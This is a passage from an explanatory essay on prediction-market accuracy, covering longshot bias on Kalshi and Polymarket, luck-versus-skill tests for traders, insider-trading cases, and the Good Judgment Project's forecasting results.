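If we ignore *a*, a value of 1.83 turns a 70-cent political contract into an 83% chance. A trader who bought such contracts would have made about 18 cents per dollar. This trader disagrees with the price but is hardly a dissenter, since they agree with the market about who will win and are only more confident.

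Weather contracts have the opposite problem on the last day. Le suggests that traders overreact to forecasts. This is compatible with Crosier's finding that Kalshi's temperature estimates were more accurate than the official ones, because a trader can have the best central estimate and still be too sure of it.

The number of trades overstates how many independent events support the political result. Le counts every trade, so heavily traded races dominate, and the data include only one presidential election. Because Trump won, every trade in Trump contracts at about 57 cents counts as evidence that favourites are underpriced. New York mayoral contracts also show the pattern, but they cover very few races. Polymarket's political contracts have an average b of 1.45, but this is weak confirmation because both exchanges list many of the same elections.

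Le allows for some of this by grouping all the trades on each event. About half of the variation in b then turns out to be noise, but politics still stands out. The three 2026 upsets in Wisconsin, Serbia and Brazil happened after Le's data ends, and including any of them would lower the estimate for politics.

In Kalshi's political contracts, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, even though economists usually expect large trades to carry more information. The gap is uncertain, and on Polymarket it is smaller and could be zero. The gap doesn't show that big bettors have worse judgement, because each large trade had someone on the other side, and whoever backed the favourite got a better bargain.

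### Calibrated about what?

Decker complained in response to the *PNAS* study that a market can be well calibrated and still be uninformative, and the study's own results support this. According to NEWSru.co.il, forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the information was still to come. They became more accurate later mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

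Le's figures for Kalshi split the Brier score, where lower is better, into the parts that Decker describes.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Crypto | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| Sports | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political prices have the worst calibration in the table but the best Brier score, because they separate winners from losers so well. Easier questions cannot explain the better score, since the uncertainty of the questions, which is the remaining part of the score, is between 0.23 and 0.25 in all five subjects. The figures give more weight to more heavily traded contracts, so a few big races may again have a large influence.

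Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix, as *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows. The study covers 6,150 Manifold contracts in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. These settled as "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for contracts on outside events. The excess optimism appeared within a day of trading, even when the person concerned never traded, but not for outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill.

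Betting that other people would miss their goals was therefore a profitable contrarian strategy, at least in play money. But when Chen and colleagues used earlier contracts to correct later prices, the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. The prices mostly failed to distinguish the goals people would meet from the ones they would miss, and a general correction can't add that information. Much of it came from the people whose goals were being traded, whose own orders accounted for 38% of the prices' eventual movement towards the correct outcome.

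To see whether markets add information, Decker compares their Brier scores with those of other forecasts. Markets consistently beat every benchmark he tried except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The *PNAS* team's finding that forecasters overestimate conflict doesn't contradict this, because a forecast can be too high on average and still identify the dangerous places better than other forecasts do.

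Decker also asks whether more money makes prices more accurate. The questions that attract the most money may be harder or easier than the rest, so simply comparing large and small markets can't answer this. He instead uses Polymarket's public records to follow traders who have just won a bet. Given the odds, winning is mostly luck, and winners tend to put the money into the kinds of contract they already trade, so some markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their questions. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker notes that the prospect of a bigger market might still persuade people to invest in better forecasts.

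### What longshots return

On cheap contracts, an error too small to notice on a calibration chart can lose buyers a large share of their money. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Buyers of longshots, defined here as contracts priced below 10 cents, paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts that paid out about 0.94% of the time. The gap is less than a quarter of a percentage point, but these buyers lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent.

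The calculation leaves out fees and compares the price of each purchase with the final payout, as if the buyer had held the contract to the end. The result depends on the method of averaging. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe use three methods, which give equal weight to each dollar, each contract, or each event. An event is Polymarket's term for a group of related contracts, such as an election with one contract for each candidate.

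| Equal weight for each | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

The same purchases can produce both losses and gains. Suppose ten events have one longshot each, and one of the ten pays out. An eleventh event is a primary with 15 outsiders, and the favourite wins. Every longshot costs 5 cents, so the winning one returns 20 times the stake.

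- A trader who puts $1 on each of the 25 longshots gets $20 back and loses 20%.
- A trader who puts $1 on each of the 11 events, dividing the primary's dollar among its 15 outsiders, also gets $20 back and gains 82%.
- If the public bets $100 on each of the ten small events and $4,000 on the outsiders in the primary, it gets $2,000 back on $5,000 and loses 60%.

Polymarket's data have both features of the example. Longshots do worse in events with many contracts, so giving events equal weight raises the return by about ten percentage points. They also do worse in the events where people spend the most on them, so weighting by dollars then lowers the return by 23 points.

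The dollar figure comes closest to what buyers lost as a group, but its interval includes zero because the figure depends heavily on a few big events. The gain under equal event weights is statistically clearer, but it depends on the price cutoff for longshots. It becomes a loss when everything below 15 cents counts as a longshot, and a clear loss when the cutoff is 20 cents.

Measured in percentage points, the largest errors are among mid-priced contracts rather than longshots. With every contract weighted equally, purchases at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and purchases at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Le found the same pattern in politics, but these errors are much larger than the *PNAS* study's overall result would suggest. Part of the difference may be due to equal weighting, which counts a contract that hardly anyone traded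 as much as one on a presidential election.

### Politics, crypto and sport

The bias also varies by subject.

| | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollar | Favourites, by dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.4% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.5% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | +0.1% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +1.8% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | 0.0% |

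In politics and crypto, longshots lost money and favourites made money under both weightings, and all these results are statistically significant. Political longshots did especially badly when weighted by dollars, losing nearly half the money people spent on them. In finance, the losses were concentrated in the contracts that attracted the most money. In weather, whether returns were positive or negative depends on the weighting.

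Sport shows no sign of the bias. The 18% gain on sports longshots has a confidence interval from −75% to +111%, so it isn't evidence that buying them is profitable. The absence is still surprising, because researchers first described the bias among American horse-race bettors in 1949. This may be because bookmakers and betting exchanges already publish good odds on most matches, which Polymarket's traders can copy or trade against when prices differ. Traders in political markets have polls, but a poll doesn't directly give a probability. The explanation would also fit Decker's comparison, in which betting odds were the only benchmark that prediction markets could not reliably beat.

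Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe test several common explanations for the losses. Inexperience doesn't fully explain them, because even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.6% on longshots. Trading fees don't either, since the losses also occur in markets with no reported fees. Impatience seems to matter more. With contracts weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.2%, compared with 3.5% for those who posted an offer and waited. Paying one extra cent for a 3-cent contract raises its cost by a third. When contracts are weighted by dollars, however, the two groups' losses were similar, at 22.2% and 17.6%.

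Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan report the same bias on Kalshi, in work that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite. Bürgi and his co-authors also model how the bias differs between traders who post offers and traders who accept them. Le's estimates for Kalshi show a bias in the same direction. More than a month before closing, b is above 1 in five of the six subjects, including sport, where it is close to 1 during the final week.

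### What a price of 3 cents means

Some of the overpricing of unlikely outcomes may come from the interest traders give up by betting against them, rather than from anyone's beliefs. Suppose a contract on something everybody knows to be impossible trades at 3 cents, with a year to run. A trader who bets against it puts up 97 cents and receives $1 at the end, a return of 3.1%. If a safe deposit pays 4%, the same 97 cents would grow to almost $1.01 in the bank, so traders have no financial reason to correct the price.

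If stakes earn no interest and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, betting against an impossible one-year claim is worthwhile only when a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true costs more than about 3.8 cents. The threshold is 0.3 cents with a month left, 18 cents with five years left, and 98 cents for a century-long contract like the one Hanson imagined for Wegener's theory. The price of that century-long contract would therefore provide very little evidence about continental drift.

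Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is the best-known example. Traders bet $3.3 million on it, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). With "yes" priced at 2.9 cents, a trader had to put $971,000 on "no" to make $29,000, as Protos calculates in *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*.

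This explains why few people sold, but not why anyone bought. Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the buyers were sincere believers. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (Neyman, 2025), he favours an explanation from Polymarket trader Jesse Richardson. People who hold "no" may want their cash back before the year ends, and selling their contracts pushes up the price of "yes". Someone who bought "yes" earlier can then sell at a profit, even though both sides know how the contract will settle.

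Neyman gives an example from the 2024 election. In late October, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost 0.3 cents, while he put her chance at 0.1%. On election day the price rose to about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted to free up money for other bets. Anyone who bought in October and sold that day got back about five times their stake, without needing a view on whether Harris would win Kentucky.

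Interest explains only part of the price of the 2025 contract. Bloomberg puts the annualised return from betting against it at 5.5%, more than the 4% from a safe deposit. The extra return may compensate traders for the risk that the exchange fails or settles the contract wrongly. The price of the 2026 version rose for another reason. Gizmodo reports that traders could also bet on whether that price would pass 5%, which gave those who bet "yes" a reason to push it up.

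Interest offers a simpler explanation for the later price of 2.1 cents than CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*, which interprets it as traders' judgement that the event is possible but unlikely to happen before the deadline. With six months left, 4% interest alone would support a price of 1.9 cents.

But locked capital can explain only part of the favourite–longshot bias. A week's interest at 4% is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar, which is too little to explain why a contract with an 83% chance of paying out would trade at 70 cents. Many of Polymarket's crypto contracts settle within hours, and longshot bets on those lose money too.

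Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe test whether a shortage of cash keeps longshots too expensive. In some events, Polymarket lets a trader use the same dollar to back contracts on several candidates, since only one of them can win. If a cash shortage were the cause, longshots should be closer to fair value in those events. Instead they lost 25.8%, weighted by dollars, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The result isn't conclusive, because the arrangement applies to events with several competing outcomes, and longshots already do badly in crowded events. The arrangement also reduces how much money a seller needs, but not how long the exchange holds it.

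Exchanges can solve the problem by paying interest on the money they hold. Kalshi began paying it on open positions in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding certain long-running contracts. With that reward, someone who bets against an impossible claim at 3 cents earns about 7% over the year, and has good reason to keep betting against it until the price is close to zero. A price that stays at 3 cents on such a contract is therefore better evidence that somebody takes the claim seriously.

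## Skill, luck and inside information among Polymarket traders

People who buy longshots lose money on average, but a few accounts have made large sums on them. Whether to trust those accounts when they next bet against the market price depends on whether their profits are evidence of judgement. Economists can examine this using Polymarket's public trading records, which show every bet an account has made.

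The most direct attempt is *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, who also wrote the study of earnings contracts. The Jerusalem Post reports that it covers 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

### A benchmark for luck

The test compares an account's profit with what the same trades would have earned if the trader had picked sides at random. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the steps:

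1. Add up the account's actual profit over all the events it traded.
2. For each event, toss a coin. On heads, leave the trades alone. On tails, reverse them, so that every purchase becomes a sale of the same number of contracts at the same price and time. All the trades in an event flip together, because they usually belong to one bet.
3. Add up the profit of this random version.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and count how often a random version does at least as well as the real account.

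Gómez-Cram and colleagues class an account as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions match it.

Suppose two accounts each made $400 over ten events. The first won $50 on each of nine events and lost $50 on the tenth. If coin flips decided whether each amount was won or lost, the account would do this well only 1.1% of the time, so it counts as skilled. The second won $390 on one event and $10 on each of five others, and lost $10 on each of the remaining four. Coin flips would match or beat its total 25% of the time, so it counts as lucky.

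| Group | Result | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled winners | Beat more than 95% of their random versions | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Made money, but not significantly | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Lost money, but not significantly | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Did worse than 95% of their random versions | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Identified by how they post offers | 0.1% |

Lucky winners, meaning accounts whose results luck could explain, took 69% of all gains on Polymarket, while skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30%. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts beat the luck benchmark, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

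A test with a 5% threshold classifies about 5% of unskilled accounts as skilled, so passing it once is weak evidence of skill. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on one set of events and tested them on others held out at random. Of the accounts classified as skilled, 44% kept that label in the second test, compared with roughly 10% of skilled mutual-fund managers. If luck alone gets an account through the second test 5% of the time, at least two-fifths of the accounts first labelled skilled must have had an advantage that carried over to other events.

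### Habits that look like skill

The persistence may reflect a trading habit rather than judgement. Suppose a trader with no special knowledge only buys contracts at 95 cents, and every price is exactly right. With equal bets on ten events, the account has a 60% chance of winning them all. If it does, the test would class the account as skilled, because the random flips turn some of the 5-cent gains into losses and only one random version in 1,024 would do as well. If the trader keeps the same habit, the account has a 60% chance of passing again on the next ten events.

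When a contract trades at 95 cents, the random versions sell it half the time, and selling usually loses. A fairer benchmark would keep the trader's bets and redraw the outcomes, making each as likely as its price implies.

It is unclear how many of the skilled accounts trade like this, but betting against unlikely events is a well-known strategy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, reported making $70,000 from $440,000 of such bets. His 16% return is much higher than the usual return from betting on favourites. But a trader who used the same strategy and only broke even in the long run could still have passed the test over a short run of events.

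Related events cause a similar problem. A trader who backed Trump in ten states in 2024 made nearly a single bet, but a test that treats each state as a separate event would count ten successes. A random split would put some of those successes in each half. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated tests of trading skill and found that 12.5 to 39.4% of the accounts identified as skilled were false positives when the tests ignored links between events, compared with less than 1% when the tests allowed for them.

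Some of the skilled accounts probably know something about the events they bet on. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, says that these accounts' trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and that the accounts react to news the moment it arrives. A habit of buying favourites wouldn't obviously produce either result.

Jia and Sun found less persistence from week to week. They followed 1,101 accounts screened for good past results. The odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times as high after another profitable week, but much of this came from accounts that had exactly zero profit one week and tended to have zero profit the next. Without those cases, knowing whether an account had just made money improved the Brier score for predicting whether it would profit the next week by less than 1%, from 0.2480 to 0.2459.

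They also tried copying these accounts with real money, at about $1 a trade. Their 20 purchases lost $3.04 in total and typically cost a cent more per contract than the original trader had paid, which shows how the price can move before a follower buys. Twenty small bets are far too few to show that copying fails. A simulated version with 283 purchases made $44, but would have lost $12 without its best trade.

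### Who ends up with the money

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits. In Jia and Sun's figures for 2026, up to mid-October, 69% of 1.54 million accounts were losing money, and the most profitable 1% of all accounts had 89% of the gains.

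Concentrated gains are not evidence of skill. If a few people bet millions on coin tosses and everyone else bets $10, a few people will still collect nearly all the winnings. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence in traders' monthly results, and they warn that even this may come from how traders were selected for the sample.

Winning accounts mostly posted limit orders and waited, while losing accounts accepted the prices on offer. A blog summary with the same title, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), adds that about one loser in five lost money despite picking the right side. A trader can do this by buying at 70 cents and selling in a panic at 50, before the contract pays out.

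Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that automated traders picked the right side only 49.9% of the time but still made $133 million, because they got good prices. Someone who is right half the time makes money if their contracts cost 48 cents on average. In Crane and Strumpf's election data, the heavy traders who held contracts on both candidates had a similar record.

Frequent trading doesn't guarantee a profit. Pew Research Center looked at the 11% of Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. The typical user in this group lost about $140. A third lost more than $1,000, and 27% gained a similar amount.

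### What did the skilled traders know?

Even a perfect test for luck would not show what kind of knowledge made a trader successful. Nechepurenko notes that the skilled class could include a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a crypto analyst, someone with a good weather model, an arbitrageur exploiting price gaps between exchanges, and an official with classified documents. Sports and politics each make up a little over 35% of the trading in the sample, and crypto another 19%, so the 3.14% is an average over very different subjects. Nechepurenko recommends testing each subject separately, although fewer accounts would then have enough bets to test.

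Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) ran such a test in *Whether Is Not When*, using geopolitical questions that Polymarket lists with several deadlines. They split each account's profit into a part from judging whether an event would happen and a part from judging when.

The US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how the split works. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, and the one for a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. These prices implied a 27% chance (20/75) that a strike, if it came that year, would come by the end of February. Someone who bought the February contract made 80 cents. About 7 cents of that came from the strike happening at all (0.27 × [1 − 0.75]), and 73 cents came from its early date (1 − 0.27).

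| Accounts that traded at least five such questions | Whether | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts tested | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Passed the luck test at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | 0% | 1.4 to 3.8% |

Luck alone would let 5% pass, so there is no sign that these traders could predict whether a war or a ceasefire would happen. Skill at timing seems to exist but is rare. Of the accounts that Fan and colleagues selected for timing on earlier questions, 22.5% passed again on later ones, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. The 22.5% rate is about half the 44% that Gómez-Cram and colleagues report, perhaps because later questions are a harder test than a random sample.

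The accounts with good timing profits also tended to post offers and wait, which suggests that part of their skill was in how they placed trades. Knowing what they had bought in the past 24 hours did not improve forecasts based on current prices. This is consistent with the finding that skilled accounts move prices in the right direction, because by the end of a day the price may already reflect what they knew.

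### Bets on secrets

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. On 23 April, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who had helped plan and carry out the operation. They allege that he used classified information to place 13 Polymarket bets between 27 December and 2 January, making about $409,881. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, also filed a complaint against him in April.

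Gómez-Cram and colleagues had identified three accounts that bought Maduro contracts just before the raid. One opened on 27 December and made $409,882, within a dollar or so of the figure in the indictment, although Nechepurenko does not say that it was Van Dyke's. If its recorded volume of $33,933 is what it paid, its contracts cost about 8 cents each on average. The luck test classified all three accounts as lucky winners because a result on a single event can never be statistically significant.

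The test can also make the opposite mistake and count inside information as skill. In May 2026, prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished "Year in Search" rankings (Macey and Enriques, 2026, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*). Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, describes an account that got 22 of 23 such bets right, including one on an outcome the market had given a 0.2% chance. If the bets were of equal size and counted as separate events, random flips would match that record about three times in a million, so the test would rate the account as highly skilled.

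The 2025 Nobel Peace Prize is also among the subjects of media reports and investigations into possible insider bets, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. A prize is an obvious target for insiders because a committee chooses the winner before announcing the name. But suspicious timing doesn't prove that anybody leaked the name, and Macey and Enriques stress that trading data alone cannot show whether a trader obtained or used information in breach of a duty.

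The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshots won 52% of the time in Polymarket's military markets, and treats this as a warning sign. Longshots should win far less often, but one surprise can settle many contracts at once. The strike on Iran settled at least 18 contracts as "yes", ten of which had been priced below 50 cents a week earlier, so a few events could account for much of the 52%.

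People looking for good contrarian forecasters have to take seriously the possibility that a spectacular win came from a leak. Suppose that, of every 100 people who buy a contract at 8 cents, one knows the event will happen, ten have reasoned well enough to find contracts with a true chance of 16%, and 89 have no special insight and win 8% of the time. About 10% of the winners will be insiders, 16% good reasoners and 73% merely lucky. Winning makes it ten times as likely that the buyer had inside information, but only 1.6 times as likely that they reasoned well.

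The risk that a winning trader had inside information depends on the question. People in the US military knew about the raid on Caracas before it happened, and Google's staff could look up the rankings, but nobody in 1915 had inside knowledge of whether continents drift. A winning longshot is better evidence of good reasoning if nobody knew the answer when the bet was placed. Contracts with a deadline seem especially exposed to leaks, since they account for 87.5% of the documented insider cases in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*.

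### The case for letting insiders trade

Macey and Enriques, law professors at Yale and Bocconi, argue that the insider trading rules for shares should not apply to prediction markets. Stock markets allocate capital and hold people's savings, and insider trading can damage both functions. Prediction markets are useful to society mainly for the information in their prices, which usually improves when someone with better information trades. Macey and Enriques would still punish soldiers and employees who break a duty of confidence, and would stop exchanges from listing contracts on outcomes that traders can easily influence. But they see no reason for a general ban on trading on non-public information.

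Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, describe a leak that made a price more accurate. Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet that Bezos would stay away. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and he didn't attend. Anyone who checked the price after those bets got a better forecast, even without knowing about the leak.

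The evidence that insiders make prices more accurate across Polymarket is weaker. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Each had opened within a week before an event, traded only in that event, and made at least $1,000. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news, but they were active in too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. Their net buying predicted outcomes very well, but this is partly because only accounts that made money were flagged. The list probably includes some newcomers who made one lucky bet. The accounts' trading volume did not significantly reduce pricing errors.

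Insiders also have a reason to keep the price wrong until they have finished buying. The day before the strike on Iran, the contract for 28 February had fallen to 7 cents. Fan and colleagues cite a report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the strike by buying in the last hours. Across 49 military strikes, the median price a day beforehand was 32 cents. Any inside knowledge of these attacks mostly reached the price too late to give the public much warning.

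### What insiders cost an honest dissenter

The first objection to insider trading is that it harms the people who trade with insiders. Suppose a contract on a coup costs 8 cents, and a trader correctly concludes from public information that the chance is 5%. If nobody has inside information, she sells 100 contracts whether or not a coup is coming and expects to make $3. Now suppose that whenever a coup is coming, friends of the plotters buy another 200 contracts from her. She still makes $8 in the 95% of cases without a coup, but she loses $276 in the other 5%, so she loses an average of $6.20 even though she judged the public information correctly. To break even, she would have to ask for almost 14 cents per contract.

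If enough people like her withdraw or raise their prices, longshots become too expensive. The economist Hyun Song Shin showed in the early 1990s that a bookmaker who fears insiders will produce a favourite–longshot bias even when no bettor is biased. If insiders are common enough, the bookmaker withdraws and the market closes.

Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to test whether better-informed traders drive away the traders who post offers. They compared contracts about a single person or company, where someone may well have private knowledge, with contracts on share indices, economic statistics and other asset prices. Trades in the first group moved prices more, as one would expect if some traders were better informed. But the traders who post offers had stayed, and they made 1.91 cents per contract in that group, compared with 0.82 cents in the second.

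In single-name contracts, people bought "yes" too often and at too high a price, from longshots to favourites. Traders who posted offers were right 63% of the time, gaining an average of 16 cents when they were right and losing 23 when they were wrong. Their gains from these optimistic buyers more than covered their losses to insiders.

Insiders haven't driven out everyone who bets against the market price, at least on Kalshi. The optimists' money goes to people who post offers and sell "yes" to them. A dissenter who expects something surprising to happen has to buy "yes" at the same inflated price as the optimists. The averages also favour traders who spread their money widely. A firm with offers on thousands of contracts can absorb a loss to someone with a tip from a fraternity party, but a trader who has staked most of her money on one well-researched opinion may lose it all to someone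 who already knew the answer.

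## The Good Judgment Project and track records built without betting money

People can also build a track record by stating probabilities and having somebody score them. They can't lose money to insiders, and researchers can see what they believed as well as what they were willing to pay. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, began a large four-year forecasting tournament to test this approach. Five university-based teams entered, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year.

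### Questions, scores and random assignment

The intelligence community chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time. The project scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores, which rewarded people who reached the right answer early.

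The tournament's Brier scores added the error on "yes" to the error on "no". Halving them gives the usual scale.

In the first year, 2,246 people took part, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The project randomly assigned them to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, to work in a team, or to trade in a prediction market. It also gave some randomly chosen participants 45 minutes of training. Without random assignment, a market might beat a survey only because better-informed people choose to trade.

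The Good Judgment Project paid everyone who answered enough questions $150, or $250 in the second year, regardless of accuracy. It rewarded accuracy with a place on a leaderboard. Teams did better than people working alone, and a short course in probability improved accuracy for the rest of the year.

### Did the best forecasters stay the best?

After the first year, the project took the five top performers from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 superforecasters into five teams of 12. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts they consulted disagreed about this plan. Some thought the winners had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average, while others expected them to improve when working together.

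They did not fall back. The table gives second-year Brier scores, divided by two, for questions open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. Participants chose which questions to answer, so superforecasters may have scored better partly by choosing easier ones. But they also led by a wide margin when Mellers and her co-authors compared scores question by question.

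AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, scores in successive years had a correlation of 0.65. Luck alone would produce no correlation, so some forecasters were more skilled than others.

But with a correlation of 0.65, the top group's scores should still move somewhat toward the average. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain much of the difference, because each superforecaster could draw on the research of 11 other excellent forecasters. Each superforecaster's later record therefore partly reflects the team's work. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that they don't know how well the same people would have done without being labeled superforecasters.

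### Surveys against market prices

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, published by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors in 2017, compares the project's surveys and markets on 261 events, with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of survey forecasts. Team surveys were more accurate than market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the averages. The surveys' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that this comparison left out the superforecasters.

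Because the teams could talk to each other and the traders could not, the result doesn't isolate the effect of asking people instead of having them bet. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, ran a cleaner test with 535 people whom the project had assigned to a market. Each trader had to give their own probability estimate before placing an order. The same people, looking at the same prices, produced both market prices and survey answers for 113 yes-or-no questions.

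| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.142 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| Also pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

The adjusted beliefs beat the price by a margin that could be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the beliefs with the price gave a more reliable improvement (p = 0.004) and beat the price alone on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that their trading had not put into the price. Manski's objection suggests this is partly because an order shows whether a trader's belief is above or below the price but not by how much.

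These markets were small, and nobody could win or lose money in them. A survey may add less to a price backed by billions of dollars.

### How a proven minority gets more weight

Dana and co-authors calculated the adjusted forecast in three steps:

1. Keep only the newest 20% of the stated beliefs.
2. Give each person a number from 0.1 (worst record) to 1 (best), based on their Brier scores on questions that have already settled. Raise it to the fourth power and use the result as that person's weight.
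3. Replace the weighted average p with p²/(p² + (1−p)²), which moves it away from 50%.

They took the settings from earlier years of the tournament, so they had not fitted them to the questions in the test.

The fourth power makes the weights very unequal. A forecaster halfway along the scale, at 0.5, gets a weight of 0.0625, a sixteenth of the best forecaster's.

| | All ten have equal records | The dissenter has the best record and the others are at 0.5 |
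| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 26% | 58% |
| After the third step | 11% | 66% |

The third step pushes the average further toward the side it already favours. This reduces an unproven dissenter's influence even more, and helps a proven dissenter only if her weight has already moved the average to her side of 50%.

Moving the average makes sense because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who saw both pieces should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives a probability of 84%. The formula turns an average of 70% into the same 84%. But if the two had read the same article, 70% would already be right.

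The project's results fit this explanation. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that large crowds of people working alone needed a big adjustment, while ordinary teams needed a smaller one. Superforecaster teams needed none, because their members had already shared what they knew.

Much of the project's lead came from its statistical methods, which Tetlock and his co-authors credit with a 35% improvement over a simple average. They credit better recruitment, training and working arrangements with about 10% each.

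The 2023 review also describes two findings about people who disagree with the crowd. Forecasters whose probabilities were closest to the group's combined forecast tended to be among the most accurate, so researchers could identify them before any question had settled. However, one algorithm improved accuracy by making bolder forecasts when the spread of opinions suggested a contrarian minority, even though it had no information about who was in that minority or their past accuracy. Most disagreement with a capable crowd may be error, but a cluster of people far to one side sometimes has information that the average underweights.

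### The comparison with intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret intercepts. People have repeated the claim since, usually to say that superforecasters beat professionals.

The data that later became public support a narrower claim. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* (Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler) reports that on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than an internal prediction market for intelligence staff. That method combined forecasts from superforecasters and many regular forecasters. Both authors are executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual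 analyst.

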